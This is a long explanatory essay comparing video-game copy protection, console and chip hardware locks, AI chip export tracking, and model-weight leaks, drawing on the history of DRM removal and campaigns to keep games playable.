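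The anonymous developer's claim that an offline game "wouldn't take very much engineering" can also be true, because it described a limited game without the regional features, which the developer expected to be harder. The city part of the game needed only the server's permission to run, and a single modder got past that in nine days. The region depended more heavily on the server, and the people who had written the server code took more than half a year to replace it, even with all of their own code. Outsiders would have had to work out much of that code for themselves.

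Frank Gibeau, an EA executive, insisted that nobody had ever raised copy protection in meetings about *SimCity* and that the company had set out to make an online game. Techdirt's *EA Labels President* expressed doubt about this. Whatever EA's motive, buyers were locked out of the game at launch. The bad launch didn't ruin sales, though, and EA sold two million copies within several months, according to Fortune (2015).

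### The online checks of 2026

Publishers returned to permission checks after the general bypass for Denuvo spread. In late April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that 2K Games and Denuvo had added a mandatory online check every 14 days to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Denuvo already required one activation at first launch, which normally lasted until the player changed something on the computer. Insider Gaming quoted a claim that neither the shop pages nor the licence agreement clearly mentioned the new check. It also asked 2K whether the checks were permanent but had no answer by publication, so the evidence for the change is what players and journalists observed.

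Like Ubisoft's design, 2K's check leaves the complete game on the player's machine, but the interval between checks is longer. Tom's Hardware expected the check to stop the bypass, because the answers would now have to come from Denuvo's own server. It did not expect the check to stop a cracker who removes Denuvo from the game altogether. If that is right, pirates would again have to wait for full cracks, which voices38 was still producing.

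The other alarm that month was mostly a misunderstanding. On 25 April an account called "Does it play?" posted that new purchases from the PlayStation store carried a 30-day countdown, and Stuff (2026) reported that it seemed to affect games bought since March. Many people concluded they would have to go online every month to keep their games. PlayStation's support staff added to the confusion by giving contradictory answers, according to Wccftech's *Sony's PlayStation DRM Mess Gets an Official Answer*, and players recalled the daily check that Microsoft had planned for the Xbox One and then abandoned.

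Sony then said that it required a single online check after purchase and "no further check-ins", but it didn't give a reason. The most popular theory, according to Video Games Chronicle's *PlayStation finally explains 30-day timer for digital games*, is that pirates were buying games, copying the permanent licences with hacked consoles, and then claiming refunds. Sony allows refunds for 14 days, and players noticed that the temporary licence seemed to become permanent after about that long. If the theory is correct, one check is enough, because it only has to happen after the refund period ends.

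The timing of a check makes a great difference to buyers. Suppose that a publisher's servers fail for a whole day.

| When the game must reach the server | Who can't play that day | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout play | Everyone | Ubisoft, 2010 |
| At every launch | Everyone who wants to start a game | Some Ubisoft games, 2011 |
| Every 14 days | Players whose 14 days have run out | 2K, 2026 (reported) |
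| Once, after purchase | Some recent buyers | PlayStation, 2026 |

If players' deadlines fall evenly across the fortnight and the game never checks early, about 7% of players are due to check in on any given day. A game that renews its permission whenever it is online would lock out far fewer players. People who spend weeks without a connection, such as on a ship, would still lose access to their games.

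How often a game checks in with its server hardly matters once a cracker deletes the check, because the program then no longer contacts the server. Frequent checks can help against shared accounts or fraudulent refunds. But Ubisoft's constant connection caused buyers a lot of trouble and probably gave little more protection against a full crack than a less frequent check would have.

### The price of real dependence

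A publisher whose server runs part of the game can't relax the rule in this way. *Diablo III* on PC needs the server throughout play, so every server fault affects every player. A server that works 99.5% of the time is still down for about 44 hours a year. Outages tend to come on release day, which is usually the busiest day and the one when the publisher knows least about how many people will play. The protection lasts only as long as the publisher keeps paying for the servers. After that, nobody can play the game unless the publisher releases an offline version or outsiders rebuild the part that ran on the server.

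Blizzard had reasons to accept that drawback that had little to do with piracy. Its server could keep a reliable record of who owned which items, and a publisher that makes money from those items after selling the game has good reason to protect that record. The game designer Raph Koster predicted in *Requiring online for single-player* that "everything you used to buy, you now rent as a service". The 12 million sales of *Diablo III* suggest that players put up with this when they like the service enough.

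A server protects only the parts of a game that can't run without it. Blizzard kept the items and monsters on its server, and it took ten years for anyone to run them without it. Maxis kept the region on its server but left the city on the player's computer, and within nine days the city could be played offline. Providers of hosted AI models keep the entire model on their servers, so their customers depend on the server for everything.

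## Do locks built into hardware last longer?

Microsoft released its Xbox One console in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke the protection in its main chip until March 2026. That protection lasted two years longer than *Diablo III*'s, even though every Xbox owner had the complete machine at home and could take it apart. Hardware locks can also fail quickly. In 2021 Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics and AI chips, limited what buyers could do with one of its graphics cards, then accidentally undid the limit within three weeks. The US Congress is now close to requiring security mechanisms for exported AI chips, and it is unclear whether those would last.

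### What a chip can hide

The owner of a PC can read and change every instruction in a game's copy protection, so the publisher can only make breaking it slow and confusing. A chip maker has two further options.

A hardware maker can store a secret key in a chip and design the chip to use the key without revealing it to the software running there. Anyone who wants the key may then have to attack the chip physically, which takes equipment and skills that few players have.

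The maker can also build a chip that runs only code the maker has signed. Microsoft signs each approved program with a private key that it keeps secret, and the console checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't produce new signatures, so an owner could study the console for years without learning how to sign a program. On the Xbox One, according to *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), permanent code inside the chip verifies the next piece of software before running it, and each stage then does the same for the one after it.

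How far "break once, break everywhere" applies depends on what the attacker gets. A master key exposes every device that uses it. If the method requires opening the machine, someone with the right tools has to repeat it on each one. But anything copied from one machine, such as a decrypted game, can spread like any other file.

### Consoles and video cables

| Lock | Introduced | First major public break | Time it held |
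|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 | Less than a year |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2009 | Less than four years, and copied discs worked from 2006 |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years and 4 months |
| HDCP version 1 (video connections) | 2000 | September 2010 | About ten years |

The original Xbox relied on 512 bytes of permanent security code, which Coding Horror's *How to fit three bugs in 512 bytes of security code* describes as rather buggy. The date for the Xbox 360 refers to the JTAG hack, which let owners run unsigned code with full control of the console. The Reset Glitch Hack followed two years later. Pirates didn't have to wait for either hack, because the disc drive was easier to defeat.

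Microsoft's engineers assumed that any layer of the Xbox One's protection might fail, so they designed the console not to depend on any single layer. Dave Weston, the company's director of operating system security, called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”, Has Finally Been Hacked*.

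The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the break, named Bliss, at the RE//verse conference. TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. It lets people run unsigned code at every level of the system and decrypt games and firmware, the software built into the device. Microsoft can't repair the flaw on consoles it has already sold. But Bliss works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* judged it impractical for widespread use. Microsoft had released the console's successor in 2020, so the lock held through the years when it protected most sales.

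The chip may be only part of the explanation. Hackers also had less reason to break the Xbox One because the PlayStation 4 was more popular, many Xbox One games also came out on PC, where they were easier to pirate, and Microsoft let hobbyists run their own programs in a separate developer mode from 2016. Still, Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* points out that hackers eventually got into other consoles of the same era, so the design probably made a difference.

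High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), created by Intel, encrypts video on its way from a disc player or set-top box to a television. Researchers analysed the first version in 2001 and found it weak, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012). Nine years later, its master key appeared on the text-sharing site Pastebin. HITB's *Intel* (2010) reported that Intel confirmed within days that the key was real and could generate valid keys for new devices. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* described the key as cracked, while Cryptography Engineering said that someone had leaked it. Either way, Intel couldn't replace the keys in millions of televisions and players.

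Intel expected HDCP to remain useful even after its master key leaked. According to TechSpot, Intel said that several hundred licensed companies would keep using HDCP and that it could take legal action against anyone selling a device that exploited the key. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) quoted a prediction that the leak might not immediately encourage piracy as the DVD break had, because DeCSS was software anyone could run, while exploiting the HDCP key required custom hardware. A commenter on the post disputed the need for custom hardware. Cryptography Engineering described the first version of HDCP as effectively dead, and its replacement uses standard encryption.

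### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's graphics cards were scarce in 2020 and 2021, partly because people bought them to "mine" Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid computer owners for doing calculations. Miners used automated programs to buy up stock before gamers could. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the $329 GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that halved its speed at mining Ethereum. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains that Nvidia wanted to make the card less attractive to miners and leave more for gamers. Nvidia also announced a separate line of processors for miners, so the limit helped it sell different products to the two groups.

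AnandTech called Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining with the GeForce RTX 3060 essentially a form of DRM. Nvidia told journalists that the limit was "not just a driver thing", referring to the software that operates the card. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia had described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

In March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, people discovered that a test version of Nvidia's own driver removed the limit. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo told TechRadar for *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. In *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted*, Notebookcheck saw the episode as evidence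 against the claimed handshake. The handshake may also have worked as intended and accepted a genuine Nvidia driver that was released by mistake. A lock in the chip gives little protection if its maker accidentally releases software that removes the limit.

The driver removed only part of the limit. Wccftech reported that it let only a single RTX 3060 mine at full speed, about 50 million calculations a second. Someone with one card doubled their output. If the other five cards stayed at half speed, a miner with six would have gone from 150 million to 175 million, a gain of only 17%. The leak helped a gamer who mined on the side much more than it helped the large buyers Nvidia wanted to deter.

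Later in 2021, Nvidia put a revised limit, called Lite Hash Rate, on more cards. Mining programs gradually recovered some of the lost speed. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limit in a driver released the next month.

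TechPowerUp judged that the limit had failed, because card prices became more acceptable only after cryptocurrencies crashed and Ethereum stopped using mining. It blamed the accidentally released driver. But even a limit that worked perfectly would have been a weak deterrent in a boom, because if the price of Ethereum doubled, a half-speed card would earn about as much as a full-speed card had before.

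### Checking where AI chips are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Tracing smuggled chips means following sales through many companies and countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, has very limited resources for this work, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

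One proposed remedy is for chips to help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 km from the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

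A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to pass. But it isn't law, and the final package had yet to appear a day after Scott's approval, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

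The Act doesn't necessarily put a lock in the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept inspections, statements from companies or location signals. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones, which gives a smuggler time to move the evidence. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are too long, since the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the main requirement.

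The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Nvidia's actions since then make Foster's account more believable.

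On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia didn't give the total number of chips in use, a starting date or the penalty for refusing, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

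Voltgrid News also lists several weaknesses, drawn partly from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Timed checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. An adversary with enough money and expertise could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

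The cost of doing that for each chip would also discourage smugglers less than it discourages gamers. Suppose defeating a lock takes $300 of parts and labour per device. That adds 60% to the price of a $500 console, but only 1% to that of a $30,000 AI chip. Physical work on every device helped make Bliss impractical for ordinary players, but a well-funded smuggler could easily afford that work.

Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. At the hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check. Another bill in the same defence package targets remote use, and Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-use rules worldwide.

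A location check with all these faults could still help an understaffed agency, though it is more useful as a lead for investigators than as a barrier. If a thousand chips should be in Malaysia and two hundred stop reporting, inspectors know which warehouse to visit first. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

### Switching chips off remotely

Foster wants to go further than location checks. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require operators of advanced chips to have a licence. A chip that won't start without a licence is much like a game that needs a server's permission to run. If smuggled, it would be worthless to its buyer as long as the lock held, whereas a location check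 only reveals the smuggling afterwards.

Nvidia strongly opposes such locks. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should have no mechanism for disabling them without the user's knowledge and consent. He pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic systems depend on Nvidia chips. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises the argument that owners can turn off a software feature such as a phone's remote wipe, and its maker can repair it, but nobody can turn off or repair a backdoor built permanently into a chip. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that had a built-in way for officials to read messages.

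The Xbox One supports the point about repairs, since Microsoft can't fix the flaw behind Bliss. A similar flaw in a shut-off mechanism could be much worse, because an attacker might use it to disable other people's computers. The scanners are a weaker argument against Foster's plan, which concerns advanced AI chips and could exempt medical equipment. Regulators could also require a shut-off in firmware, which the maker can update, but that would give smugglers more chances to tamper with it.

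Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers might reasonably avoid a chip that the US government can turn off. According to PC Gamer, China's internet regulator summoned the company in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, and Nvidia denied that they did.

The Chip Security Act itself doesn't require a kill switch. In August 2025, Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relayed a report that the bill left one possible. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, counters that the text explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it cites says only that the Act may not be read as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban and wouldn't stop Congress from passing Foster's plan later.

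### Keeping weights encrypted during use

Chips can also protect the AI model. A company can encrypt the model's weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor needs them unencrypted in memory to run the model. Whoever administers the computer can copy them from there. Confidential computing prevents this by having the hardware encrypt the memory or block access to it, even for the computer's operator. Before the company sends the key that decrypts the weights, the chip provides a signed statement of which hardware and software are running. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre chips since the H100.

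Hardware locks appeal to AI companies because they could let a company run a model in someone else's data centre without trusting everyone who works there. Some known weight leaks began with people who had legitimately received a copy, and hardware locks would let such people use a model without receiving a readable copy. The locks do nothing to stop jailbreaks or distillation, which need only the model's answers.

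Physical access is again the weak point. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with confidential computing. It also undermined the signed statements for Nvidia's chips. The attacker has to reach the machine, which is difficult in a guarded data centre but easy for a customer who owns the building. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of attack.

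Weights are also harder to protect than a chip's location because every machine that runs a model holds the same weights. Suppose attackers can defeat the hardware in ten of a thousand machines. If the hardware reports location, the authorities can still track the other 990, but if it keeps the weights secret, the attackers get the whole model from the first machine they defeat.

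## Why do publishers remove copy protection from what they sell?

Player protests have led some publishers to remove copy protection within weeks, but usually the company also faced a lawsuit or a stronger rival. Other publishers ignored complaints for years and removed the protection only when it no longer brought in enough money to justify its cost. Players tend to credit their own protests when a publisher removes protection.

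| Restriction | Introduced | Withdrawn | Pressure besides complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG's hidden CD software | 2005 | November 2005 | Security flaws and lawsuits |
| *Spore*'s activation limit | September 2008 | Loosened that month, gone from one version by December | Widespread piracy |
| Xbox One's daily check | Announced June 2013 | June 2013 | A cheaper rival without the check |
| DRM on iTunes music | April 2003 | 2007 to 2009 | Record labels' dependence on Apple |
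| Denuvo in *Resident Evil Village* | May 2021 | April 2023 | A crack and ageing sales |

### Three protests that worked

In 2005 Sony BMG, then one of the four major record companies, sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows PCs. The software hid itself from the computer's owner, and malicious programs could hide in the same way. Mark Russinovich, a security researcher, exposed it on 31 October. Within about two weeks, malicious programs that hid this way were circulating and Sony BMG was recalling several million discs. Texas and groups of customers sued. In 2007 the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for computers damaged in attempts to remove the software.

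The security hole made this scandal much worse than an ordinary complaint about limits on copying, because it gave regulators grounds to act and alarmed people who had never wanted to copy a CD. But Sony BMG gave up only that software, not DRM altogether. It was the last of the four major labels to sell downloads without DRM through Amazon, joining in January 2008.

Electronic Arts released the game *Spore* in September 2008. Buyers could activate it on three computers and then had to ask EA for permission to use another. Protesters gave the game more than 2,000 one-star ratings on Amazon. EA replied that fewer than 1% of its customers had ever tried to activate a game on more than three machines. That may be true, but someone who buys a new computer every three years would need a fourth activation after nine years, when EA might no longer care about *Spore*.

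EA raised the limit to five that month. In December it began selling *Spore* on Steam without the activation software, although Steam ties each game to a customer's account. EA gave up little by relaxing the rule, because pirates had an unrestricted copy before the official release. TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, estimated that people downloaded the game illegally about 1.7 million times that year. EA used online restrictions again in *SimCity*, less than five years later.

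Microsoft backed down the fastest. On 6 June 2013 it said that the Xbox One would have to go online every 24 hours or stop playing games, and that publishers could restrict the resale of discs. Four days later Sony announced that its PlayStation 4 would have neither rule and would cost $399, $100 less than the Xbox One. Microsoft dropped the daily check on 19 June.

Players who disliked *Spore*'s activation limit couldn't buy the game from another company, but anyone annoyed with Microsoft could order a PlayStation. Microsoft's console was also still five months from release, so the company could change the rule before anyone owned one. It did have to give up some features that relied on the check, such as playing a game without its disc and sharing a library with family members.

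### How music lost its DRM

When Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003, the major labels required DRM on the songs to prevent illegal copying (Zhang, 2014, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*). Apple's version let the songs play on its own iPods but not on other companies' portable players, so a customer with 200 purchased songs would have to replace them to switch to another brand. This tied the labels' customers to Apple, which gave Apple the stronger position in negotiations over prices.

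In February 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter offering to drop DRM if the labels allowed it. He pointed out that in 2006 the labels had sold more than 20 billion songs on unprotected CDs and fewer than 2 billion as protected downloads. DRM covered less than a tenth of the music sold, and pirates could copy the rest from a disc.

In April 2007, EMI became the first major label to let Apple sell its songs without DRM. The other majors let Amazon do so before Apple, which helped them build up a competitor to Apple because Amazon's files also played on iPods. They reached a deal with Apple in January 2009, when it agreed to replace its standard price of 99 cents with three prices, from 69 cents to $1.29. Customers had complained about DRM since Apple's store opened, but the labels dropped it when it had become a problem for them too.

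EMI dropped DRM before the other three major labels, and Laurina Zhang used that difference in timing to estimate how DRM affected sales. The study covers 5,864 albums by 634 artists from all four majors, with monthly sales in shops and online between 1992 and 2011. It compares the change in sales of EMI albums after they lost DRM with the change for similar albums that still had it. In an invented example, an EMI album goes from 100 sales a month to 120 while similar albums from other labels go from 100 to 109. Sales were rising anyway, so only the difference between 120 and 109, about 10%, counts as the effect of removing DRM.

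Zhang also found that removing copy protection raised digital sales by 10%. The gain was about 30% for albums that sold poorly, while bestsellers gained nothing. Zhang's explanation is that sharing helps people discover music they don't know, and most people have already heard the hits on the radio.

The improvement in EMI's files could also explain the rise in sales, since the new files played on more devices and, on iTunes, had better sound. Zhang tested this with artists who had recorded for more than one label, such as Al Green. When EMI dropped DRM, sales also rose for the less popular albums that its artists had made for other labels, although those albums had not improved. That is quite strong evidence for discovery. Zhang also found no sign that sales of EMI's albums had been growing faster than other labels' before the change. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* appeared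 in *Management Science* in 2018 with the same 10% result.

The gain in a label's total sales depends on its mix of hits and obscure albums, so it need not be 10%. If a label sells 1,000 copies a month of one hit and 10 copies each of 20 obscure albums, a 30% gain on the obscure albums adds 60 copies to a total of 1,200, or 5%. By Zhang's estimate, a label that sold only hits would neither gain nor lose sales.

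The result may not carry over to games. Someone who likes a shared song can buy the artist's other albums, but a player who has finished a pirated story game has already experienced most of what the publisher was selling and may have to wait years for a sequel.

### When Denuvo stops paying

Game publishers often remove Denuvo after launch. Tom's Hardware lists *Doom Eternal*, *Two Point Hospital* and *Devil May Cry 5* among games that lost it on or around release day, and *Monster Hunter World*, *NieR: Automata* and *Resident Evil Village* among those that lost it later. It attributes most removals to public outcry or to pirates already having the game. It also mentions reports that Denuvo charges publishers monthly, per activation, or both, so removing the software ends those charges.

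When copy protection carries a continuing fee, a publisher has reason to remove it once the fee exceeds the revenue it protects. Suppose, using invented figures, that protection costs $10,000 a month and a tenth of a game's sales depend on it. If the game takes $5 million in its first month, the fee protects $500,000. If it takes $50,000 in its twelfth, the same fee protects $5,000. Real games seem to reach the point where protection is no longer worth the fee early. The economist William Volckmann found that removing Denuvo after 12 weeks cost no revenue on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

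*Resident Evil Village* is a rough test of whether embarrassment makes publishers remove protection sooner. In July 2021, two months after Capcom released the game, the cracker Empress published a version that ran more smoothly than the one on sale. Digital Foundry, which measures game performance, confirmed the difference. Paying customers had a strong grievance, and the protection no longer kept pirates out. Capcom fixed the stuttering within weeks but left Denuvo in the game until April 2023.

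The most recent case is *The Adventures of Elliot: The Millennium Tales*, which Square Enix released in 2026. The company removed Denuvo from it in December, according to PlayGround.ru's *Square Enix удалила защиту Denuvo из The Adventures of Elliot*. The commercial explanation predicts a removal some months after launch, but the timing alone doesn't establish the company's motive.

This explanation applies to only some AI restrictions. A filter that stops competitors from imitating a model loses its value once better models are freely available, much as Denuvo loses its value once few people are still buying the game. But a filter against help with biological weapons stays useful as long as the model can give dangerous help that people can't easily find elsewhere.

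### What the ratings show

Players seem to give games with Denuvo lower ratings. Zike Cao studied user comments on the review site Metacritic and found that the protection led to significantly lower ratings across the board, according to the Rotterdam School of Management, where Cao was an assistant professor. "Significantly" is a statistical term here, meaning that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small. The school's notice doesn't give the size of the drop, so we can't tell from it how much a publisher should worry.

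The title of Cao's paper, *Revenge after "Freebies" Are Gone?*, raises the question of who wrote the comments. Metacritic doesn't ask users to prove that they bought a game, so some of the low scores may come from people who had hoped to play it for free. A publisher loses nothing directly when those people stay away. Other low scores surely come from buyers. Tom's Hardware describes years of complaints about limited activations, failed online checks and stuttering, though Denuvo denies that its software slows games down.

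Low ratings from either group could put off other customers. A publisher may accept that risk during the first weeks to avoid competing with pirated copies. Once a crack is out, the protection no longer prevents that competition but still draws bad ratings. Customer anger can therefore speed up a removal that already makes commercial sense, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the anger or the commercial case mattered more.

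### Protection that people put up with

Publishers have often kept copy protection despite players' protests. Players have criticized Denuvo since it appeared in 2014, and publishers still buy it. Blizzard never gave the PC version of *Diablo III* an offline mode, even after making one for consoles. Ubisoft and EA did stop requiring a constant connection for *Assassin's Creed II* and *SimCity*, but only after about a year.

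Streaming is the largest exception. In September 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, approved a common method for browsers to play DRM-protected video. Its members voted 108 to 57 in favour, with 20 abstentions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, resigned in protest. Most viewers never noticed the new standard, but it made DRM less of a nuisance for them because they no longer had to install separate software to watch films.

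Copy protection makes film streaming subscriptions workable, even though it doesn't keep the films off pirate sites, where copies often appear within hours. Without it, some subscribers would pay for one month, download several hundred films to keep, and cancel. A shop that sells songs one at a time doesn't have this problem, because the customer has already paid for each song.

Subscribers also have less to resent. Someone who buys a film for $15 and later loses it has lost property, or at least feels that way, while someone who pays $15 for a month of Netflix expects access to end when the payments do. Netflix works on a television, a phone and a laptop without viewers having to think about licences, and it is often less trouble than piracy. A minority of viewers do notice the DRM, for example when they get a blurrier picture because the studios don't trust their browser.

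The same happened in music. The labels dropped DRM from the songs they sold, and then most listeners stopped buying songs. Spotify and Apple Music encrypt the files that subscribers save for offline listening, and streaming now brings in more than two-thirds of recorded-music revenue. Microsoft's Game Pass subscription similarly requires a console to go online about once every 30 days, a milder version of the rule that caused an outcry in 2013. By early 2024 the company counted 34 million subscribers.

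Netflix even tightened its rules without lasting damage. In May 2023 it began charging American customers who shared a password with people outside their household. Many threatened to cancel, but Netflix gained nearly six million subscribers worldwide that quarter.

Like Netflix subscribers, customers of hosted AI models pay for use, usually by the month, and don't expect to keep the model. But viewers don't notice a film's DRM as long as it works, while an AI safeguard that is working as designed can still block a paying customer's innocent question.

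### What happens when the servers shut down

Players have a separate grievance when a publisher switches off an always-online game's servers. By April 2024 Ubisoft had done this to *The Crew*, a 2014 racing game, and its buyers could no longer play it. Rodriguez-Amat (2026) recounts in *Stop Killing Videogames* that the shutdown caused outrage among players and later led the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir to bring a court case in France in March 2026.

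Ross Scott, who makes videos about games, started the campaign Stop Killing Games that spring. It asks for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. It doesn't ask them to keep servers running or hand over their rights, and the organisers told EU officials that they wanted the rule only for future games. Their EU citizens' initiative needed a million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. It collected more than 1.29 million and met the minimum in 24 states, according to the European Commission (2026).

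The Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied on 16 June 2026 that it would not propose this one. In *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), it instead offered talks with publishers and consumer groups, to begin by the end of the year. The talks aim to produce a voluntary code of conduct for the end of a game's life. Even if the industry agrees to one, the code would not require offline modes or tools for private servers, according to The Express Tribune's *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal* (2026).

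The Commission's main reason was that copyright gives publishers exclusive control over their games. It also mentioned costs, confidential business information and the security risks of unsupported software. It believes existing law already helps buyers. Out of Games' *The European Commission Answers to the Stop Killing Games Movement* (2026) explains that sellers must state how long the contract lasts and how it can end, and that a buyer who gets less than they could reasonably expect may be entitled to a partial refund.

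These objections are much stronger for some games than for others. The Commission noted that certain games, mostly single-player ones, go online only to check that the copy is genuine. Buyers of those games already have the whole game, so copyright and trade secrets are poor reasons for keeping the check. Where the server runs part of the game, as it did for *SimCity*'s regions, an offline version takes much longer to build. A publisher that releases its server software instead may expose code that it still uses in other games.

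In 2025 the British government also declined to act, answering a petition by saying that it had "no plans to amend UK consumer law on disabling video games". Parliament debated the issue that November but did not change the law.

California came closest with its Protect Our Games Act, which Assembly member Chris Ward introduced and the state Assembly passed by 43 votes to 16 in May 2026. According to 3DM's *曝“停止扼杀游戏”法案彻底失败！资本的大手发力施压* (2026), publishers would have had to warn players at least 60 days before a shutdown, then either provide a version that works without the server, release an update that allows offline play, or refund the full price. Rodriguez-Amat adds that the bill made exceptions where security or legal problems ruled out continued play.

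The Entertainment Software Association, which represents the big American publishers, opposed the bill. It argued that the duty would raise prices and hurt small studios most, according to 3DM's *停止扼杀游戏”法案引争议！欧美游戏业界集体反对* (2026). It also pointed to games that use music, cars or actors' likenesses under licences that expire. Expiring licences are a real problem for a racing game full of branded cars, but much less of one for a game whose makers invented everything in it.

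On 29 June a Senate committee of eleven members voted four to three in favour, with four abstentions. The bill needed six votes, so the abstentions defeated it. A campaign volunteer accused the association of misleading senators and said that the campaign had no budget or paid staff in California. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) shows that the committee agreed to reconsider the bill but lists no further action. The two-year legislative session has since ended (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*), so supporters would need to introduce a new bill. A weaker California law, passed in 2024 and now in force, makes sellers tell customers when they are buying only a revocable licence.

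The campaign is continuing. Holt (2026) reports in *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* that the campaign was "seriously looking" at a federal bill in the United States. Rodriguez-Amat thinks the petition could still influence the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act.

In 2024 Ubisoft made a concession that no law required, promising offline modes for the two later games in the series. *The Crew 2* received one in October 2025. Ubisoft did not do this for the original game, but volunteers released a substitute server for it in September 2025, about a year and a half after the shutdown.

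## Have AI models been leaked or copied the way games are?

NovelAI, Meta and Mistral each lost control of a model's weights between 2022 and 2024, and free copies spread quickly. As of early December 2026, no leading lab's current flagship model is publicly known to have leaked. Competitors can imitate a hosted model without its weights by training their own model on its answers. In 2026, American labs accused Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale.

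### Three models that got out

On 3 October 2022, the subscription service NovelAI launched an AI that draws anime-style pictures. Three days later, hackers attacked its server and released the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Anyone with a suitable computer could then run the model for free, while subscribers were paying $10 to $25 a month.

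The leaked model spread quickly in China, where most people couldn't use foreign image generators. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission artists. They compared orders for anime character drawings, which the model could produce, with orders for wallpapers, which it mostly couldn't. They report that the average price of the drawings fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%.

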